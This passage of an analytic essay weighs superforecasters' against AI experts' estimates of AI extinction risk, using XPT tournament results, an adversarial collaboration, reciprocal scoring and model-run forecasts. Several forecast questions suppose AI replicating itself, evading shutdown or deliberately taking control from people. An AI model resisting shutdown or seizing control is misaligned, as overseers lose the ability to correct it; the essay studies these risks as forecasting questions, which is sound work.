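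The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is also a median, so it benefits from pooling in the same way, but pooling can't remove a mistake that most of the group share.

### Accuracy and views about extinction

FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

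This is a problem for anyone who prefers the 0.38% estimate because of the superforecasters' record. If the habits that produce accurate short-run forecasts also led to low extinction estimates, the most accurate participants should have given lower numbers. Clancy's argument used intersubjective accuracy, which did go with lower estimates, but it measures how well people predict other people's answers.

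The result is not decisive. Even if FRI could use all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would be uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of −0.3 would show up as about −0.15. FRI could therefore have missed a moderate link between accuracy and either low or high estimates.

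### Four results that surprised both groups

The largest surprises came from three benchmarks and a competition. MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth result came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Here are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened, with the ratio between them:

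| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were surprised too. On average they gave these four outcomes a one-in-four chance, and all four happened. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in the XPT, the experts expected the first Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. It came in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

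### How much the four results are worth as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the ratios in the last column measure the evidence for the experts over the superforecasters. If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, enough to overturn almost any prior confidence in the superforecasters.

Treating the four results as independent and multiplying each group's probabilities implies that the superforecasters gave the whole set a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts about one in 500. Hardly anyone who forecast MATH and MMLU in 2022 would have agreed to odds that long, because a forecaster who learned that AI had done far better than expected on MATH would have raised their forecasts for the other three.

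If all four results depended instead on a single fact, whether AI progress would be fast, the evidence would favour the experts less. In the extreme case, the three benchmark scores would be as high as they were whenever AI won Olympiad gold by July 2025. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of Olympiad gold, the least likely of them, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. That favours the experts by only about 3.7 to 1. Another approach treats each group's four percentages as rough measures of one belief about the pace of AI. They average 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

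The true ratio is probably a little above these two figures, because the four results are not exactly the same event. If they amounted to two independent tests, the ratio would be about 8 to 1, the square root of 65. Still, the lower figures are safer to use. The same people made all four forecasts in the same months and erred in the same direction each time, as one would expect if one mistaken belief lay behind them all. Multiplying the ratios would count that belief four times. FRI also highlighted these four results because they were surprising, from a set that contained other indicators of AI progress, and this selection makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

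An older experiment points to the same shared error. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, including MATH. As Sarma and colleagues recount, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and actual performance landed in the far right tail of their predictions. The superforecasters, supplied by the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, so good general forecasters weren't bound to get AI wrong. The experiment overlaps with the XPT in time and subject, so it isn't a fully independent test.

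Clancy's 3 in 4 confidence in the superforecasters, which he stated before any of these scores came out, shows what the numbers do to the ranking claim. His odds were 3 to 1. If being right about AI progress went hand in hand with being right about extinction, the new evidence would change his confidence as follows:

| Reading of the four results | Strength in the experts' favour | Confidence in the superforecasters, starting from 75% |
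|---|---|---|
| One shared error, average of the four | 2.5 to 1 | 54% |
| One shared error, least likely result | 3.7 to 1 | 45% |
| Four independent results | 65 to 1 | 4% |

The assumption behind this table is too strong, because a person can be wrong about benchmarks and right about extinction. Suppose there is only an even chance that the two go together, and that if they don't, the four results are equally likely whichever group is right about extinction. Setting that common probability at 17%, midway between the two averages, the strength of the evidence falls to

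(0.5 × 24.6% + 0.5 × 17%) ÷ (0.5 × 9.7% + 0.5 × 17%) ≈ 1.6

and Clancy's 75% falls to about 66%. On that reading the ranking claim survives, though with less support. The ceiling claim needed about 76% confidence even before the AI results, and they push it further out of reach.

### Climate technology and the experts' optimism

The experts may have done better on AI because they knew the field, or because they tended to expect rapid change in general. The climate questions suggest this tendency played some part. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

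In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were closer on AI, which moved quickly, and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology, which moved slowly. This may be why the two groups came out nearly equal across all 38 questions. The experts' expectation of faster progress in both fields fits the suspicion that people enter a field partly because they expect great things from it.

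However, the climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, and a hydrogen specialist's mistake is weak evidence about what an AI researcher knows. Expecting a technology to improve quickly is also different from expecting it to kill everyone. The climate forecasts were too hopeful, so they aren't evidence that experts exaggerate disasters.

### A follow-up with 22 people

A defender of the 0.38% estimate can reply that someone may be badly wrong about how well AI will do in mathematics and still be right that it won't wipe out humanity. The XPT gives this some support. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If the two groups mostly agreed about the near future, their small differences about it are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap in their risk estimates for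 2100.

FRI had already looked for the cause of that gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after the XPT's discussions persuaded neither side, FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and closer contact. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

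Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Several concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, a further sign that a good record doesn't by itself lead to a low estimate.

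The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The participants debated in writing and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. The sceptics also read a series of essays arguing that this century could be decisive because of AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

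The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small convergence was a response to news. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released weeks before the project began.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and both groups could state their opponents' case much as the opponents did. The difficulty of killing the last survivors doesn't explain it either. When FRI asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

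### Which questions would change minds

The participants and FRI proposed about 250 questions, most of which would resolve by 2030 and might show who was right about 2100. The participants forecast 33 of these in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

FRI ranked the questions by *value of information*, meaning how much a person expects the answer to improve their logarithmic score on the catastrophe question. For example, someone might put catastrophe at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they would move to 28% if it did and to 15.7% if it didn't, the answer is worth about 2% of what they would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will happen. That is close to the value of the best questions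 for the median concerned participant.

These are the group medians for some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can replicate itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
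| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

(METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

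The mathematics question matters most for the reply about extinction. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel problems than the concerned group did, and neither group expected the answer to change its view of catastrophe much. The concerned group would even have become slightly less worried. Both groups also gave AI a good chance of mastering coding, 65% among the concerned and 70% among the sceptics. Judging by the participants' own statements, a surprising result on MATH or at the Olympiad shouldn't settle much about extinction.

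The METR question came closest to dividing the two groups, and its answer was among those expected to reduce their disagreement most. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk rises tenfold, but the two sides are still at 1% and 25%.

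The sceptics expected little to change their minds partly because their estimates were so low to begin with. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The groups also forecast each question separately, so nobody knows how far their estimates would move if several alarming things happened at once. The 5% figure therefore understates how far all the evidence by 2030 could move them.

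For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters did, but wouldn't change it if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects trust in peers' reasoning rather than social pressure. Either way, superforecasters who rely on one another's judgment aren't fully independent, so the XPT superforecasters' agreement on a low number is weaker evidence than the same agreement among as many independent forecasters would be.

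### Two views of how the world changes

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the remaining disagreement largely to a difference of worldview. In its account, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted without real examples.

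Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% among the sceptics, 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also gave only a 2% chance to economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070, against 43% among the concerned.

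The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and several thought the danger deserved serious attention. The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either worldview is among forecasters or researchers.

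### What the reply about extinction can and cannot protect

The collaboration partly supports the reply. The sceptics' main reasons for a low estimate were that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, that people would probably learn to control AI, and that 2100 is too soon. Only the last depends directly on how fast AI improves, so someone who got every benchmark forecast wrong could still be right about the other three.

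The four results are relevant to the last reason, though. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and faster progress makes that assumption more likely to hold. So by their own estimates, if they underestimated the pace of AI progress, the risk is at the 1% ceiling rather than comfortably below it.

The four results are also indirectly relevant, because a reader who relies on the superforecasters for their record is relying on their judgment, and these results tested that judgment on AI. If the assumption that the world changes slowly led them to underrate AI on MATH and MMLU, it may also have led them to underrate how quickly AI could gain power. But the same assumption served them fairly well on hydrogen and carbon capture, where they were closer than the experts. The reply therefore works better for the ranking claim than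 for the ceiling claim. The experts' lead on benchmarks is too small and too indirect to overturn the ranking alone, but the superforecasters' miss removes a reason to think their figure is precise.

### Newer forecasts and the questions due in 2030

Superforecasters don't always expect slower AI progress than experts do. FRI runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It asked them when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

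The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses. Another possible explanation is that forecasting is their own field, and the people who knew a field best again expected the fastest change in it. Either explanation would make their old estimate of 0.38% a poor guide to what they would say now. One question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and this one will stay open until an AI system passes the yardstick.

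The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and covers the cost of hydrogen, the share of electricity from solar and wind, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the number of major international health emergencies. Both groups expect about two such emergencies by 2030 that kill at least 10,000 people each.

The two groups differ most clearly on the AI question of whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote an influential book about superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, so it would take roughly 26 such no results to offset one yes. Asking one person avoids an argument over definitions, but it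 makes the outcome depend on his standards. A yes would also reflect the same misjudgment about the pace of AI as the four results of 2025, so multiplying its ratio by theirs would count that error again.

We will learn much less from the XPT's questions about disaster by 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01% and the experts put it at 0.35%, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

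FRI does not settle how much a group's success on the 2030 questions should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100. The collaboration's participants have already given a partial answer, and it is discouraging. If METR or a similar organisation finds none of the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median would fall only to about 23%, and the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

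## Testing without the final outcome

Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if AI kills everyone, and if it doesn't, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% will both look reasonable in 2100. To get measurable results sooner, researchers have scored people on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates, and have begun to forecast smaller disasters that AI might cause, which are easier to count.

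### Paying forecasters to match each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay for accuracy on questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser does the following:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone for a forecast.
3. Find the median forecast of each team.
4. Pay each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, with the most money for the smallest distance.

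Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea in terms of a *Schelling point*, the answer people choose when they want to match each other but can't communicate. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

Paying forecasters for matching answers doesn't guarantee that they work hard on them. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If all of them answer zero, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so three lazy forecasters could collect the prize. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and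 that everyone believes people who do it reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too.

A more general version treats each forecaster's research as a signal, a number that differs from the true answer θ by random error. More effort makes the error smaller. A forecaster who submits f loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − average of the others)² + the cost of effort

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's estimate of θ and their estimate of what others will say. With only their own signal to go on, both estimates equal the signal, so they report it honestly. A bigger prize makes more research worthwhile.

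This result depends on the signals being right on average. Suppose instead that every signal is too low by the same amount b, because everyone has read the same flawed arguments. Every forecast and the average then fall by b, so the distance between them, and therefore what each forecaster earns, stays the same however large b is.

Karger and colleagues discuss forecasters who suspect other forecasters of bias. They answer that organisers should recruit people with strong records, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions. But the dispute is about whether a record on ordinary questions carries over to AI extinction, so this answer assumes what the method was supposed to test.

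### How reciprocal scoring performed

The first experiment used questions whose answers would be known within weeks, so that Karger and colleagues could check whether the method reduces accuracy. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told the third group that its forecasts would not be scored. Seventeen superforecasters also took part, competing to be closest to the actual outcomes.

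The table gives each group's median error, measured against the unscored group's average and spread. More negative figures are better.

| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across five points of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

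The two scored groups made about equally accurate best guesses, and both beat the unscored group. The group scored on outcomes did slightly better when the researchers also counted people's estimates of unusually low and high values. But that measure rewards a narrow range, so it is a poor test of how people judge unlikely results.

The experiment is good evidence that scoring forecasters on how closely they match respected peers can replace scoring them on outcomes when useful data are easy to find online and the answer will be known in less than four weeks. The participants could expect the superforecasters to look up the same case counts and oil prices, but there are no similar data to look up on AI extinction.

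The second experiment came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated the toll if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies, such as a mask mandate or a ban on indoor dining, or either of two bundles of policies. Nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted, so the teams competed to match each other's estimates.

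After two weeks without contact, the teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. They thought a mask mandate, mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save over 40,000 lives that year. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Other studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders were effective, though the forecasters considered them the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the forecasters had in mind a stricter stay-at-home order than most American states imposed.

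The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against the real numbers, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was 110,212, and about 317,000 people had died by 29 September. So with three months of 2021 left, at least half of these proven forecasters were already too low by a factor of about 2.9 or more. If the superforecasters had underestimated the risk of AI extinction by a factor of 2.9, the true risk would be 1.1%, and the ceiling claim would be false. The errors are understandable, because a pandemic's death toll is hard to predict and the forecasters gave wide ranges. But two independent teams agreed closely about policies while the group as a whole was far off about the number of deaths.

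Most forecasters seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%.

### Predicting colleagues and judging the risk

FRI adapted this idea for the XPT's questions about 2050 and 2100, but its assumption that people who worked hard would reach the same answer failed there. After four months, the superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction was still an eighth of the AI experts'. To win a prize, a participant had to know what two groups thought.

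Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, gave much lower estimates of risk. This was Clancy's first reason for trusting the superforecasters. The encouraging explanation is that predicting other people takes good judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute treats this as a hypothesis in its announcement of the results, and plans to check over the coming decades whether the participants who predicted their colleagues well also predicted events better.

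Someone could get the same result just by knowing the group. A person who has spent years on forecasting sites knows that superforecasters usually give low answers to dramatic questions, and can predict their median without any view on whether it is right.

People may also have assumed that others thought as they did. Suppose five participants put a risk at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 7% and 30%, and each guesses that the group's median equals their own number. The median is 1%, so the first three people miss it by less than one percentage point, the fourth by 6 points and the fifth by 29. The people with low estimates predict the median better, although nobody knows anything about anyone else. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so only people with high estimates can miss a low median by many points. Measuring the misses as ratios would weaken the effect, since 0.1% is wrong by a factor of 10 and 30%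 by a factor of 30.

Scores on real events don't show the same pattern. On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, accuracy was almost unrelated to people's risk estimates. A reader of FRI's announcement also pointed to a forecasting contest Scott Alexander ran in 2023. Alexander had singled out Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford for strong results. The reader noted that all three gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but warned that the sample was tiny and the people moved in overlapping communities.

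A better test would look at how well people predict the group they don't belong to. To predict the superforecasters accurately, an AI expert has to understand people who disagree rather than assume that everyone thinks alike. If the experts who did this well still gave lower estimates than their colleagues, that would be real support for the ranking claim. For now, intersubjective accuracy is weak evidence for the low estimate.

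### Published medians as an anchor

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that reciprocal scoring works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no better way to predict each other's forecasts than by looking for the truth. They doubt that more effort helps on AI extinction, because so little evidence bears on the question.

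The other condition has been harder to meet since FRI published the XPT's results. Participants in a similar tournament can now look up the medians, 0.38% and 3%, adjust them slightly for recent news, and expect the others to do the same. The medians become a focal point, so estimates would cluster more tightly from one tournament to the next, and the growing agreement would look like progress even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

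This is a good reason to discount any future agreement among forecasters who know the earlier results, but it doesn't apply to the 2022 estimates, since participants gave their first forecasts without seeing one another's. Earlier estimates such as Ord's 10% were already public, but they were well above both groups' medians.

Karger and colleagues had claimed less for such methods in their 2022 paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They wrote that even modest gains in information, reaching only one to five years ahead, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. That may well be true, but it doesn't help us choose between two estimates for 2100.

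### Forecasting smaller harms with AI models

People would survive a cyberattack that costs billions or an accident that kills a thousand people, so forecasts of such events can be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject probability estimates for AI extinction, accept forecasts of AI milestones such as test scores and economic effects. Those events aren't unique or rare, so past success at predicting them is evidence of future success.

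In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast AI harms of many sizes. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, with no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline number is the median of the four forecasts, and FRI repeats the process every week.

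The models forecast events ranging from modest losses to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, over periods from six months to 2100. They also forecast the total harm from AI-related epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions. Deaths, illness and economic damage all count towards the thresholds for these totals. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates to $2.2 million per death.

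In May and June 2026, FRI also asked its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about catastrophe. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains, the panel's question was whether AI would directly kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. This is almost the same as the XPT's definition. AIRO's question requires AI to be the "proximate cause", and FRI calls the two questions similar. The medians for an AI catastrophe are as follows:

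| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AIRO's medians are close to those of the XPT's AI experts and far from those of its superforecasters. For 2100, the models' figure is almost six times the superforecasters'. FRI takes the models seriously because they now score about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions. Anyone who trusts the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk because of their scores therefore has the same reason to trust the models' higher ones.

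A defender of the low estimate can reply that the models made their forecasts four years later, after rapid progress in AI, and that superforecasters might also give higher numbers today. The models also learned from text that expresses a lot of worry about AI, and they can look up the experts' published medians, so their forecasts may partly repeat the experts'. And the four models come from only two companies. These are fair reasons to count AIRO as much less than four independent opinions. But a defender who uses them is judging forecasters by their sources and likely biases, and critics want to judge the superforecasters' estimate the same way.

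These figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was about 18% of their median for AI catastrophe. For the experts, the share was 25%. Applying those shares to AIRO's 12.3% gives an extinction risk of about 2.2% to 3.1%. Applying them to the LEAP experts' 5% gives 0.9% to 1.25%, on either side of the one percent ceiling. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different groups and questions.

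The models and the LEAP experts give similar estimates of catastrophic risk from causes other than AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the models' median is 8.5% and the experts' is 4.2%. Subtracting each group's figure for AI leaves 2.5% and 2.2%, so nearly all of the gap between the two totals comes from the models' higher estimate for AI.

The models' estimates also differ. For 2050, Opus 5's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The figures also change from week to week. FRI's launch post gave the risk by 2050 as 6%, but Tim Harford's *Financial Times* column of 23 September gave it as less than 5%.

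### Whether small disasters reveal the chance of large ones

Harford sees an advantage in forecasting a range of harms, because people can observe the smaller losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks". This works for asteroids because small and large impacts come from the same population of rocks. It would work for AI only if the same process produced both small and large disasters.

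FRI's panel offers a way to check whether forecasters believe this. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Under the XPT's definition, a catastrophe has to kill about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the 50-death threshold.

Suppose the chance of a disaster falls steadily as the death toll rises, in proportion to 1/x^α, the model that Taleb and colleagues use for wars and pandemics. If α is 0.5, so that a disaster ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, then the experts' 62% for the smaller event implies a risk of catastrophe by 2050 of about 0.02%. Their actual answer was 2%, a hundred times higher. To get 2% from this model, α would have to be about 0.21, which would make a disaster ten times as deadly only about 40%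 less likely. (The calculation treats the 62% as if it covered deaths only, so it is approximate.)

The experts could believe that AI disasters have such an extreme distribution. More likely, they expect a catastrophe to happen differently from a typical accident. The panel most often expected the smaller event to come from an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. An AI that deliberately takes control from people would be a different kind of event, and we could learn little about its probability from even many infrastructure failures. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before the death toll reached 10%. If so, frequent small disasters would make the largest ones less likely.

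Harford's column also has a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider what form it would take. The demand might have gone to laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Likewise, a forecaster could be exactly right about the total cost of AI incidents and still be wrong about what kind of incident comes next.

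Small disasters would also do little to separate the superforecasters from the experts. The superforecasters on the panel gave the smaller event a 70% chance of happening by 2050, and the experts gave it 62%. If it happens, that favours the superforecasters by about 1.13 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the experts by about 1.27 to 1. So the superforecasters are not complacent about AI accidents, and even a deadly accident would not count against their group.

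Smaller harms can test some other disagreements much sooner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, asked 272 international AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be over 85%. The LEAP experts gave their smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. Their event had a lower threshold for deaths and the same threshold for financial losses. The 18 risks probably overlap a great deal, so the two groups may be closer than these figures suggest. But if no such event has happened by 2031, that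 will count against the estimates in the 2025 study.

### The models' own record

FRI's case for AIRO repeats the argument for the superforecasters' 0.38%, with AI models in their place. In July 2026, FRI announced that an AI model had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in the newsletter Telling the Future, explains that parity means the test did not detect a difference between the two, which does not show that they are equally good. AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still running in August. The newsletter's author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He adds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability.

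The same author thinks AI's main advantage is speed. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and it can support almost every step with a historical base rate. That advantage largely disappears on a question without a suitable reference class.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggested that human forecasters had adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change, as startups adapted to low interest rates. A human or machine forecaster that relies on base rates from that period could be accurate for years and then fail when the pace changes.

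For now, people often check AI forecasts against other forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's AI system whether the rate of common colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander found the agreement encouraging, but acknowledged that the ideal test would be to wait until 2040. Like reciprocal scoring, this comparison can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share.

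Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He thinks the next task is to learn how AI forecasting skill "decays" on other kinds of question, and he described three such kinds after talking to people at FRI.

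Conditional questions ask how likely one thing is if another happens. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters, and FRI is preparing a better test. AIRO relies on this skill when it asks models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. In September, the models estimated that faster progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42, but nobody knows how good they are at such adjustments.

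Causal questions ask what a particular action would change, which people usually can't observe. FRI is testing AI models on these questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it repeatedly. Replays could also test forecasts of very small probabilities, although Alexander doesn't mention this use. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 0.38% chance, researchers could replay the game 10,000 times. They would expect the outcome about 38 times, give or take 6, if the forecast was right, and about 300 times if the true chance was 3%. A game has fixed rules, so accurate forecasts would support premise 3, about small probabilities, but not premise 4, about events without precedent.

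The third kind of question, about AI progress, is the closest to the dispute over extinction. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this among the failures, although he says some experts don't think there is a general problem. If the AI forecasters do underestimate AI progress, AIRO's risk figures are probably too low as well, because the models forecast higher risk with faster progress. The LEAP experts do too, and their median for 2030 is more than 12 times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

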